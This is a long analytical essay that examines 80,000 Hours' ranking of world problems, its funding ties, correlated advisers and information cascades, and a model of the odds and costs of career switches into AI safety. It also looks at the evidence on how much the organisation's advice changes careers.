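Arden Koehler, the staff member who made the final decisions on earlier versions of the list, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours regularly surveyed experts and "generalist advisors who share our values" but didn't publish their answers. Koehler also started from the previous list and adjusted it in response to new information. This is a sensible way to use old research, but it can preserve old mistakes. It also means that agreement between a new list and the last one isn't fresh evidence.

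A commenter pointed out that the six outside advisers named on the website all had close ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours consulted many others, and that the main difficulty was finding credible experts willing to give their time. People who shared the organisation's values were often keener to help. This makes the advisers more alike, even if nobody intends to exclude critics.

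80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* cites Coefficient Giving and Forethought as sources of advice. Coefficient Giving is also 80,000 Hours' largest donor. It gave more than £20 million of the about £45 million donated up to January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, while the next largest donor gave between £1 million and £2 million.

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly two-thirds of 80,000 Hours' income from 2012 to 2024. A list it published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, has 13 grants to 80,000 Hours worth $39.4 million, including about $36.7 million from before 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* show a total income of about $54 million for 2012 to 2024. The share is approximate because some of the money may have arrived after the year of the grant. Four of the grants, worth $10.6 million, were for marketing, so the funder also paid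 to bring the advice to more readers.

Coefficient Giving also funds the field those readers may enter. Alexander Berger writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its grants "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 onwards. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, now a large research training programme whose alumni mostly work in AI safety. Someone could therefore learn about AI safety from 80,000 Hours, train at MATS and join a research group, and take each step as further confirmation that the field is important, even though the same grantmaker had funded all three.

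Forethought and 80,000 Hours share a co-founder, MacAskill. Another Forethought founder, Tom Davidson, previously worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving, which now recommends Forethought to other donors, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Forethought's *Donate* page reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new problem ranking. Extreme power concentration, one of Forethought's main subjects, ranked second, and many of the emerging challenges had appeared in a single Forethought paper. But 80,000 Hours had previously listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" as an emerging problem, so Forethought didn't introduce the whole subject.

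### Whether their agreement is independent evidence

Three organisations that agree provide less evidence than three strangers would if they have read the same papers and discussed them with one another. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, then:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

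If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide slightly less than two independent ones would. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people 80,000 Hours consults. If it is high, asking more people from the same circle will add very little, but one well-informed outsider could add a lot.

The funding probably doesn't explain why 80,000 Hours ranks AI first. It already did so in 2016, and the first Coefficient Giving donation on its donor list dates from 2017. Shared ideas are a likelier explanation, since 80,000 Hours had adopted Coefficient Giving's three-factor scheme for comparing problems. Funders can also make agreement more common without changing anyone's mind, by choosing to support people who already agree with them. All 13 grants came from Coefficient Giving's programme on global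 catastrophic risks, which would probably have been less willing to support an adviser that ranked education first.

The three organisations can still learn from the outside world. Berger spent years overseeing grants for global health and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger describes expecting AI progress to slow each year and repeatedly being wrong. That change of mind is better evidence than another endorsement from a long-standing believer, because it followed events that none of these organisations controlled. But it is mainly evidence about the speed of AI progress, and much weaker evidence about whether the next person would do more good in AI safety or in preventing pandemics.

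The agreement is good evidence that the case for AI safety persuades informed people who share certain values and methods, but weaker evidence that the ranking is correct.

### Recommendations that nobody writes down

Readers can also copy one another's mistakes even when everything on the 80,000 Hours website is accurate. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued this in *The career and the community* (2019), an essay for people already involved in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours often answered criticism by pointing to articles that it said gave the right advice. Ngo took no position on whether they did, but argued that the people around a reader were making strong recommendations of their own.

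In Ngo's account, jobs at effective altruism organisations carried high status because the people who held them gave out money and advice. They believed in the work and didn't want to criticise their friends' employers. Younger people admired them and wanted to stay in the same social circle. Each organisation also had a reason to encourage as many applications as possible. The large number of applicants made the jobs look like an obviously good choice, and the many rejections made them more prestigious. Ngo called this an information cascade, because people assumed that so many other applicants couldn't be wrong.

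While looking for work, Ngo believed that it would be easy to get into AI safety. Ngo got this impression mostly from other students, and couldn't recall any 80,000 Hours article that said so. Similarly, earning to give became unfashionable although no prominent figure had attacked it. Ngo therefore blamed the wider movement more than 80,000 Hours, and concluded that publishing only true statements was not enough to produce good outcomes.

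Ngo suggested that most new graduates spend their first few years building skills, contacts and credentials outside the movement, partly because people with a wide range of experience would notice opportunities that everyone else had missed. For example, 80,000 Hours recommended politics by 2019 but had not done so a few years earlier, and Ngo wondered what else it was overlooking.

Ngo's explanation is plausible but rests on personal observation, and Ngo acknowledges that many of the essay's claims lack evidence. Some jobs may also be popular because they are good. Distinguishing a cascade from sound independent judgement would require knowing what applicants believed before they saw where others were applying.

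80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a collection of interviews about the organisation's flaws, contains similar criticism from people whose work its staff admired. One contributor thought its advice was generally good but worried that people took it "as gospel" because it had "cornered the market" on career advice within effective altruism. Another thought that readers remember little more than a headline, so later corrections don't reach everyone who saw the original claim.

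Another contributor thought the movement treated about ten career paths as legitimate when people could make a difference in dozens. They explained that an adviser gains little by researching a path that only three people could follow successfully, so the best career for a particular reader may never appear on any list. A single adviser writing for a large audience has this blind spot however good the research is, and everyone who relies on the list shares it. 80,000 Hours has since expanded its list to more than 20 career paths, which only partly solves the problem.

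### Reporting one view and acting on another

People in effective altruism have debated how to learn from others without all coming to think the same thing. Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they ignored whether other people agreed, though they can still use those people's arguments. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account who disagrees and how trustworthy those people are.

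Aird recommends being willing to report your own impression but acting on the belief you hold after taking other people's views into account. For example, Aird's own impression was that the movement should pay more attention to the risk of a permanent dystopia. Few people who had studied existential risk seemed to agree, so Aird gave the idea less weight in research and career decisions but still mentioned it to others, partly to avoid information cascades. In the example of people choosing between two problems, everyone following Aird's rule would announce what their research had found. Each could still make the choice that seemed best overall, and later people would have all the evidence.

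A commenter replied that people might do better to act on their independent impressions, for three reasons. Their careers would then reflect the community's full range of opinion, whereas if everyone acted on the same combined belief, they might concentrate too heavily on the most likely scenario. People also understand their own reasons better than other people's, and someone who defers to an expert may later find that the expert's view implied a different choice. Finally, work can be more motivating when its value seems obvious to the person doing it.

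Aird accepted the last two reasons but not the first. Suppose Alice thinks X is more important and Bob thinks Y is, but each respects the other's judgement and Alice is much better suited to Y. Both may then prefer Alice to work on Y and Bob on X. Aird also thought it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed opinion on every subject relevant to their career. People could instead keep track of their uncertainty and spread out across several problems.

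Another comment pointed out that this requires knowing where people and money are already going. It suggested using job offers as a clue, since an employer willing to pay for a kind of work may have seen a shortage of it. This clue is less useful when the job's funder also helped shape the ranking, because the reader may be counting one opinion twice.

Aird's rule is sound for conversation, but newcomers can see where people work more easily than what those people privately think, and some evidence about a problem appears only after somebody has worked on it. A community therefore benefits from having a few people who act on unusual views, even if most of them turn out to be wrong. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) discusses a model in which some people, called entrepreneurs, put too much trust in their own information. The group can eventually learn the truth if the entrepreneurs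 are extremely overconfident, but it can still get stuck on a mistake if they are only slightly overconfident.

### Published reasons and readers' own lists

80,000 Hours does a good deal to discourage blind trust. Its problem profiles give reasons for working on each problem and some of the main uncertainties. It tells readers they may be able to catch some of its mistakes, offers a process for making their own list, and links to lists from the United Nations and the Global Challenges Foundation. It also points out that people work better on a problem they have chosen and understand for themselves. Elsewhere, it describes doing your own research as a way to avoid "mistakes others are making", and presents deferring in part to other people as an alternative.

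These safeguards are real, and a chain of people silently copying one another has none of them. But the safeguards only help readers who use them, and the average visit to the website is short. Even readers who make their own lists may repeat the original errors if they use the same three factors and the same articles.

The best defence of relying on the ranking is that most people would choose worse without it. One participant in the debate about *Independent impressions* gave the example of taking a doctor's advice about a minor ailment without checking the reasoning. Comparing world problems is at least as hard as diagnosing an ailment, and few readers can spend months on it. But doctors can watch thousands of patients recover or get worse, so they have much more opportunity than career advisers to find out when they are wrong.

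It is reasonable for readers to follow a source that is better informed than they are, as long as what they know also reaches that source. 80,000 Hours reports that feedback on earlier lists has changed its views. Cascades can also end quickly because they rest on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a small amount of new public evidence can change what everyone does. 80,000 Hours could supply some of that evidence by publishing each adviser's answers separately, anonymously if necessary. Readers would then see which positions on the list nearly all the advisers support and which divide them almost evenly.

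## The case for encouraging more applicants than there are jobs

Advice that brings in fifty applicants for every job can still do good if a few people achieve far more than everyone else, because finding one of them may justify many failed attempts. 80,000 Hours relies partly on this idea. In its May 2026 strategy, it assumes that career impact is "often heavy-tailed in the most important areas", meaning that it expects a small minority of people to account for much of the total impact.

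80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning in its advice to individuals. *Be more ambitious* tells readers to rule out paths that could do serious harm to them or the world, then seriously consider the one that would turn out best in the top 5% or 10% of scenarios, even if it probably won't work out. If many people follow this advice, many of them will fail.

### How unequal people's work is

In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd summarises an informal review of the research that he did with Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving. Many ordinary jobs are light-tailed, with the top 10% of workers producing about a quarter of the output and the top 1% producing 3% to 4%. In heavy-tailed fields, such as science and publishing, the top 10% produce anything from a third of the output to nearly all of it.

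Differences in success can exaggerate differences in ability. Daniel and Todd point out in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list over 25 times longer than the median bestselling author. A commenter on the Forum version thought that such an author was probably only a little more talented, with a slightly better marketing team, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales.

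Luck also affects results, so a wide search helps only if employers can partly predict how well different applicants would do. A lottery, for example, has very unequal prizes, but nobody can improve the result by choosing ticket holders more carefully.

People probably differ widely, and partly predictably, in how well they do complex work. Suppose a project succeeds only if all of its 20 steps go right. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of projects, while someone who gets each right 90% of the time completes 12%. The best evidence comes from science, where scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad at school predict later publications. 80,000 Hours concludes that predictable differences are probably heavy-tailed in some important fields, though less so than past results suggest, and that employers in those fields should invest heavily in advertising and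 selection. This is a stronger argument for searching widely for researchers than for operations staff.

*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* raises a more basic objection. Most results depend on so many people that it makes little sense to divide the credit among individuals, and if anyone did, nobody would stand out by a factor of hundreds. The essay's conclusions have since been softened. It accepts that comparing two specific options can still be useful, and an employer choosing between two applicants only needs to make that kind of comparison.

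80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) found that whether applicants should worry about being replaceable in a crowded hiring round depends on how ability is distributed among them.

### Alice's gamble

MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) models this question. MacKinlay, a research scientist who works on AI for science, starts with Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety, and will return to her old job if she doesn't find one.

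The model measures everything in dollars, and counts good work as equal to a donation that would do the same amount of good. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that one application succeeds.
- *λ* is the number of applications Alice makes per year.
- *c* is what a year of searching costs her.
- *S* is her yearly gain if she succeeds: the good she does in the new job, minus the pay and donations she gives up.
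- *ρ* is her discount rate. At a rate of one-third, a lasting gain is worth three years of it, which might suit someone who expects AGI soon.

Successes arrive at a rate of *λp* per year, and each is worth *S*/*ρ*. Searching is worthwhile while the expected gain per year exceeds the cost:

*λpS*/*ρ* > *c*

The break-even chance per application is therefore:

*p*\* = *cρ* / (*λS*)

The value of the whole attempt, if Alice stops after *ℓ* years, is:

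(*λpS*/*ρ* − *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*λp* + *ρ*)*ℓ*)) / (*λp* + *ρ*)

The second part is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted. It is always positive, so larger savings increase the gamble's expected gain or loss but can't change whether it is worth taking.

Six months of searching costs Alice $25,000, so *c* is $50,000 a year. If she succeeds, she loses $78,000 a year in pay and donations. With two applications a month and a discount rate of one-third, *cρ*/*λ* is about $690, which matches MacKinlay's figure. The table shows the results for different estimates of the good she would do.

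| Good done in the new job per year | Alice's yearly gain (*S*) | Break-even chance per application | Chance of a job within six months at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $12,000 | 5.8% | 50% |
| $100,000 | $22,000 | 3.2% | 32% |
| $150,000 | $72,000 | 1.0% | 11% |
| $1,000,000 | $922,000 | 0.08% | 0.9% |

In the second row, an attempt with a 68% chance of failure breaks even. If Alice's real chance per application were 5%, the attempt would be worth about $10,000 to her, but at 2% she would lose about $7,500 on average. An attempt that will probably fail can therefore be reasonable, but a small error in estimating the odds can make it a mistake.

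The answer depends even more on how much good the job does. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that an additional early-career researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars in donations, though the result is very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows. At $3 million a year, Alice would break even if one application in 4,200 succeeded, so someone who accepts that estimate will find almost any attempt worthwhile.

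### How many applicants the field can use

The second part of the model deals with how many people should apply. Each year *N* people compete for *K* posts, and employers hire the best *K*. Applicants don't know how good they are. An extra applicant improves the result only if they are better than the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired, and then only by the difference between the two.

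Because the number of posts is fixed, each extra applicant also means one more person who fails to get one. MacKinlay counts the public cost of a failure as the good that Alice stops doing while she searches, mainly her donations of $18,000 a year, and excludes her lost pay.

The best pool size is the point at which one more applicant's expected addition equals this cost. If *MV* is that addition per year, *b* is the yearly public cost of searching and *δ* is society's discount rate, then:

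*MV* = *b* × (1 − e^(−*δℓ*))

With Alice's donations, a six-month search and a discount rate of one-third, the right-hand side is about $2,800. People should keep joining the pool until the next person would add less than $2,800 a year.

How soon that happens depends on the distribution of talent. MacKinlay compares two:

- Exponential talent has a light tail. If the average applicant would do *μ* of good a year, then *MV* = *μK*/*N*.
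- Fréchet talent has a heavy tail, which gets heavier as its shape parameter *a* falls towards 1. With many posts and a large pool, *MV* ≈ *s*/(*a* − 1) × (*K*/*N*)^(1 − 1/*a*), where *s* sets the scale.

For example, suppose that the average applicant would do $50,000 of good a year under either distribution, and that *a* is 2.

| Applicants per post | Next applicant adds, light tail | Next applicant adds, heavy tail | Added by a successful applicant, light tail | Added by a successful applicant, heavy tail |
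|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | $8,900 | $50,000 | $89,000 |
| 18 | $2,800 | $6,600 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 | $199,000 |
| 104 | $480 | $2,800 | $50,000 | $288,000 |

The best pool has about 18 applicants per post under the light-tailed distribution and about 104 under the heavy-tailed one. In the heavy-tailed case, encouraging people to apply is still right even though 99% of attempts fail.

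Suppose an adviser wrongly believes that talent is heavy-tailed and attracts 10,400 people for 100 posts. If talent is in fact light-tailed, the failures cost about $86 million, slightly more than the roughly $85 million of good done by the 100 people hired.

Ordinary performance data would hardly show whether the tail is light or heavy. In this example, the top 10% of people would do 33% of the good with the light tail and 35% with the heavy one. The difference is clear only among the top 1%, who would do 6% with the light tail and 11% with the heavy one, and a young field has few such people to study. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, or one in 33. That would be too many applicants per place if the tail is light and too few if it is heavy.

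### What a successful applicant adds

Alice's estimate of the good she would do is too high if it includes what the runner-up would have done. The third part of the model corrects this. If *N* similar people compete for *K* posts, each succeeds with probability *K*/*N*, so someone who succeeds adds *MV* × *N*/*K* in expectation.

If talent is exponentially distributed, this equals *μ* however many people apply, because the people who clear a given standard exceed it by the same average margin whether the standard is high or low. With a larger pool, the person hired and the person displaced are both better, and the two improvements cancel out.

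If talent follows a Fréchet distribution, the margin grows with the standard, in proportion to (*N*/*K*)^(1/*a*). Someone who wins a very crowded contest is probably exceptional and well ahead of the runner-up. More applicants therefore make Alice's success more valuable, though less likely.

In the light-tailed example, Alice adds $50,000 a year if she succeeds but loses $78,000, so she shouldn't apply even if there are few competitors. In the heavy-tailed example, the amount she adds passes $78,000 at about eight applicants per post, though it must also cover the cost of the search.

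In the model, every displaced candidate returns to their old job. In practice, some would take another post in the field and displace someone else, as in Todd's example of Amy and Bob. *Impact above Replacement* considers comparing a worker with someone barely talented enough to enter the field, which makes sense if each displaced person displaces the next. A successful applicant would then add more than the model estimates.

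### Why the best number for applicants may not be best for the field

The gains and losses Alice considers differ from the field's. She counts her lost pay, while the field, as MacKinlay defines it, loses only her donations. She may also enjoy working on AI safety herself, or credit herself with everything the job achieves.

MacKinlay concludes that the differences can produce too few applicants or far too many. With light tails, well-informed people like Alice don't apply because the pay cut outweighs what they would add. With heavy tails, they keep applying long after the field has enough applicants. In one such case, the best pool is about 30,000 people, but the actual pool exceeds 400,000. MacKinlay explains the excess by comparing Alice's hurdle of $690 per application with a public cost of $18,000 a year. Applying costs her so little that she continues even when it would be better for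 the field if she stopped.

Two shortcuts in that comparison exaggerate the excess. The $18,000 figure is based on a very long search, whereas the model's threshold for six months is about $2,800. The $690 is the hurdle for a single application, but Alice makes up to twelve in one attempt, which raises her hurdle to about $8,000. With both corrections, a well-informed Alice gives up sooner than is best for the field, even if she takes no pay cut.

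The model therefore doesn't show that too many people generally apply when applying is easy. There could still be too many if applicants overestimate their chances, ignore the runner-up, or value working in the field for its own sake. All three are plausible, but they depend on what applicants believe and want, which the model can't establish.

The result also depends on whether the applicants' own losses count. If the public cost included all of Alice's $50,000 a year, the best pool in the example would shrink from 18 to about 7 applicants per post with the light tail, and from 104 to about 14 with the heavy one. If applicants have no donations or useful work to give up, as is true of many students, the public cost is zero and the model sets no limit on how many should apply. A wide search may well be good for the field, but much of the case for it depends on leaving out the losses of applicants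 who fail.

Advisers don't bear those losses either. 80,000 Hours notes that an extra user of its website, job board or videos costs it almost nothing, so reaching people outside its target audience is not very costly. That is true for its own budget, but some of those people may spend months on unsuccessful applications. MacKinlay worries that organisations in this position will try to maximise applications instead of good matches.

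### How the assumptions bias the result

The model assumes that employers rank applicants perfectly, which makes a large pool look more useful than it is. If imperfect tests halved what each extra applicant adds, the best pool size in the example would fall from 18 to 9 applicants per post with the light tail, and from 104 to 26 with the heavy one. The pool shrinks more in the heavy-tailed case because the benefits there depend on spotting a few exceptional people.

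Little is known about how well AI safety employers do this. The olympiad results show that tests can predict some scientific success, and research reviewed by 80,000 Hours links early-career performance to lifetime publications, even after allowing for luck. But publications are an imperfect measure of useful work, and predicting who will publish a lot is different from choosing among a hundred strong candidates for one job. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people usually don't know what predicts performance or how to combine the predictors.

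MacKinlay also leaves out the work of reading applications, reasoning that overwhelmed employers stop looking. But an applicant can't improve an employer's choice if nobody reads the application. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a heavy workload for employers, who have to sort through growing numbers of applications, some prepared with AI, and says that applicants may together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. One applicant, in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, suggests telling people who doubt their fit not to apply. This would reduce the workload, but it would also discourage good candidates who lack confidence.

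Treating applications as independent makes Alice's chances look better than they are, as MacKinlay points out. Suppose one in ten people like her has a 32% chance with each application and the other nine have none. The average chance per application is still 3.2%, but her chance of getting a job from twelve applications is about 10%, rather than the 32% she would have if applications were independent. But she can learn from early rejections. After five of them, the chance that she is one of the strong candidates falls from 10% to less than 2%, so she could stop and keep more than half of her savings.

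The assumption that failed applicants gain nothing makes a large pool look worse than it is. Some learn skills they can use elsewhere, and others find a way to work on AI safety in their existing job. If such gains halved the public loss from each failure, the best pool size would double with the light tail and quadruple with the heavy one. But in the model, Alice can also return to her old job immediately, which MacKinlay considers optimistic.

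Individual accounts can't settle how these effects balance. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, by a former software developer whose attempt to switch failed, advises readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried the same move.

### What MacKinlay recommends

Choosing the right pool size requires knowing how many applicants there are and how talent is distributed among them, and people considering a career change know neither. In a revised version of the post *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, MacKinlay gives this as the reason for thinking the advice is poorly calibrated. MacKinlay adds that the problem is probably milder for people early in their careers, who have less to lose, and that someone founding an organisation would need a different model.

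MacKinlay advises people in Alice's position to work out their break-even chance, apply for a few jobs before resigning, and seek a career-transition grant, treating a refusal as evidence against leaving. Anyone still unsure could donate the money they would have spent on the attempt. Applying before resigning is the most useful of these suggestions, because Alice gives up little by doing it and it tests the number she knows least about. A grant refusal is weaker evidence, since funders make mistakes and have limited budgets.

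MacKinlay asks employers to publish how many people apply, reach interview and receive offers, by type of work and seniority, and to tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Employers could also pause applications once they have enough. MacKinlay asks advisers to record their predictions about who will succeed and publish how accurate they were, and suggests that funders or advisers survey successful and unsuccessful applicants about what they spent or gave up in the attempt.

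Acceptance rates would help Alice estimate her odds, but wouldn't show whether the field needs more people like her. To find that out, employers would have to compare the later work of people hired from small and large applicant pools. If larger pools had produced much better hires, the case for a wide search would be stronger. If the hires were about equally good, the extra applicants would mostly have led to more rejections.

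## How much advice changes what people do

A ranking can fill gaps or crowd a field only if it changes what people do. 80,000 Hours has fairly clearly changed some careers, but nobody has measured how many. Most of the evidence is people's own accounts of what influenced them. When an outside researcher checked some of those accounts in 2019, she estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect by a factor of two.

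### What people in effective altruism report

In the 2024 EA Survey of people in effective altruism, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in the movement. 80,000 Hours also reports that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections.

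About 2,080 people took the survey. The invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, welcomed anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely". Nearly a fifth of respondents came through 80,000 Hours, which could have inflated that organization's score. Excluding them lowers the score from 59% to 53%, still higher than for any other factor, so recruitment explains little of the result.

The wording of the survey questions matters more. Respondents could tick every factor that had helped them get involved, and ticked almost four on average. If each organisation counted everyone who named it, the same person would appear in several impact reports. The 34% comes from a question about the previous 12 months and combines the website, podcast, job board and advising calls. Someone who heard a useful interview counts the same as someone who changed profession. The equivalent figure in 2022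 was 31%, but respondents could choose only three factors that year, so the small rise may not reflect a real change.

The survey also misses many relevant people. Someone who read the ranking and joined an AI company, but never took an interest in effective altruism, would probably not have taken part, and neither would most people who read the ranking and ignored it. Coefficient Giving came closer to surveying the field when it asked people what had mattered in their path into work on long-term priorities. Many of them named 80,000 Hours too, according to its staff, but those answers also rely on memory.

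Neither of the EA Survey questions measures whether people chose a different problem. Changes in which problems they favour are more informative, and Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* tracks these back to 2015. Respondents have given AI risk steadily higher priority, and by 2024 it was level with global health at the top, as we would expect if they were following 80,000 Hours' ranking.

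Other problems fit that explanation less well. Between 2022 and 2024, animal welfare rose in the survey while biosecurity fell, although 80,000 Hours ranked pandemics above factory farming. Respondents were evidently not just following its ranking. AI systems also improved a great deal in those years, which could have raised concern about AI even without career advice.

*EAS2019 cause prioritization*, Rethink Priorities' report on the 2019 effective altruism survey, found that 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on after joining the movement. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, which is about 23% of all respondents. But friends, events and books may have persuaded them as much as any ranking did.

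Nobody can yet compare preferences before and after 80,000 Hours made AGI its main focus in April 2025, because the 2024 survey was due to close on 31 December that year. In February 2026, Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still summarised the 2024 results, and a reader asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

### Advising calls and headhunting

Advising reaches fewer people than the website, but gives each of them much more attention.

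| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Applications to speak with an 80,000 Hours adviser grew tenfold in four years, but the number of calls has changed little since 2022, and most applicants never speak to an adviser. 80,000 Hours has since raised its bar for accepting applicants and planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026.

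80,000 Hours reports on its page *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* that 76% of the people it has advised said they changed their plans to something with higher impact. The figure is high, but advisers choose people who were already likely to make such a change. Another version of the page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, describes the service as most helpful for people who hope to work on one of the listed problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI".

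A fair test would compare people who had a call with similar people who did not. Huon Porteous, whom 80,000 Hours chose to lead its advising team in 2025, had once applied for advice and been turned down. One case proves little, but other rejected applicants may also have entered this work. If many did, the 76% figure greatly overstates the effect of the calls.

Some of the more convincing evidence that people act on 80,000 Hours' advice comes from advice it later regretted, because it had no reason to exaggerate its influence in those cases. Its *Our mistakes* describes people it advised in 2017 who were still following its old recommendations on AI safety research after it had raised the level of computer science ability it thought they needed. Most were graduate students in machine learning. It also describes an adviser who was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research.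 The person advised published work to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing that it might contribute to dangerous technologies.

Headhunting gives a clearer view of individual cases. Since restarting the service in 2023, 80,000 Hours has run 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Recent searches may still lead to hires. The service produces many more introductions than known placements. In the last quarter of 2025, hiring managers contacted 647 people they had not known about before.

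Headhunting placements are stronger evidence than a person's memory of why they changed plans, because the employer can say whether it had already found a candidate. 80,000 Hours reported 15 placements in 2025 and concludes that the jobs would otherwise probably have stayed unfilled. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that these particular people would not have got the jobs, since the employers might have hired someone else. We also learn little about the effect of the ranking from headhunting, because staff mostly match jobs with people who already want this kind of work.

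### Counting plan changes

For years, 80,000 Hours measured its success mainly by counting plan changes. Originally, a person counted if the probability they gave to pursuing a career, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20%, they attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible story about how it happened. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped this rule in 2015, partly because such shifts were hard to measure and partly because the rule did not distinguish the cause people credited from the actual cause.

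Under the new rule, 80,000 Hours counted people who said it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Donating an extra 10% of income also counted, but changing one's mind about the most pressing problem counted only if it led to a different job, course or donation. Staff left the harder question of what people would have done anyway to a separate evaluation every year or two.

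They then scored each change by its expected counterfactual impact. A score of 1 was typically a pledge to donate, and a change with a score of 10 was worth ten times as much. By the end of 2018, staff had recorded over 130 changes with a score of 10, according to the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*. A score of 100 usually meant a move into a more senior position. Donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner at over $1 million in extra donations.

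Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people whose changes had scored highest for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for it than the organisation had claimed, which led to her estimate of a twofold overstatement. Coefficient Giving was 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the check was not fully independent, but a funder has good reason to find out what its money achieves.

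80,000 Hours reviewed its records and found that five changes with scores of 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easily it could change people's careers, especially when they already had ties to effective altruism and might have got help elsewhere. When it had only sped up a move, it had also not fully accounted for the skills and experience the person would have gained by moving later.

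80,000 Hours replaced its old scores with two measures. The first counts people who took a different job or graduate course and estimated at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The second uses detailed case studies of the changes that seem most valuable. In its review of 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 changes of the first kind and a net 11 of the second. It also lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018 and 2019 by 20% and raised its estimate for 2016 and 2017.

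The organisation's 2022 user survey shows how quickly the numbers shrink as the standard rises.

| Result in the 2022 user survey | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 2,138 |
| Said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact | 1,021 |
| Took a different job or course, with at least a 30% chance that 80,000 Hours made the difference | 266 |
| Judged by staff to be a moderately or highly impressive case | 88 |
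| Judged by staff to be among the most impressive cases | 19 |

If all 266 people were exactly at the 30% threshold and their estimates were correct, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. The true number could be higher, because many people never answer surveys, or lower, because respondents may want to please an organisation they like. Eighty people would be a large addition to a field of about 1,100, but these changes covered every problem 80,000 Hours worked on. Another 26 respondents said 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, often by demoralising them or leading them into work that suited them badly.

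Several programmes can also claim credit for the same career change, so adding up their claims would count some careers more than once. 80,000 Hours summarised this survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism, covering how both organisations and other resources influenced respondents' careers.

The former head of impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours has acknowledged that its detailed case studies take hundreds of hours, lag events by years and depend on judgements about which staff often disagree. Most of the studies are based on interviews by its own staff, and outsiders can't check them because 80,000 Hours can't publish them. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports the number of calls, clicks and hours of attention, but no total for plan changes.

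### What paid marketing achieved

80,000 Hours' paid marketing offers a test of whether reaching more people reliably changes more careers. Staff thought the results generally met or exceeded their expectations until a 2025 analysis led them to cut the budget. They published the analysis's conclusion, that promising users cost too much to attract, but not the figures behind it.

Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the newsletter gained about 283,000 subscribers, while annual applications for advice rose by about 3,800. That is 13 extra applications for every 1,000 extra subscribers, compared with 20 for every 1,000 subscribers in 2022. The newer subscribers were probably less interested in changing careers, though some people who apply for advice don't get the newsletter.

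About half of the EA Survey respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours had found the organization on their own, for instance by searching for an ethical career. They may be easier to influence than people who click on an advertisement, but they were already looking for this kind of work and might have found another adviser.

The analysis therefore gives reason to doubt that audience size shows how many people the ranking influences. It doesn't show that advertising doesn't work. By early 2026, staff had formed a small team for paid marketing and design and were hiring for it again.

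### Policy jobs and the 2024 ranking

80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career ranking in August 2024. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the organisation's job board listed an average of 63 AI-related vacancies a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, which staff describe as "coinciding with" the new ranking. The ranking change is probably not a clean natural experiment, because demand began rising before it.

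The rise began about a year before the ranking changed, so the ranking can't have started it. The growth in governance jobs was at least part of why the ranking changed, since 80,000 Hours gave it as one reason for moving the field up. Its editors also choose which vacancies its job board lists, so if staff came to think policy work more valuable, that could have raised both the field's rank and the number of policy jobs listed.

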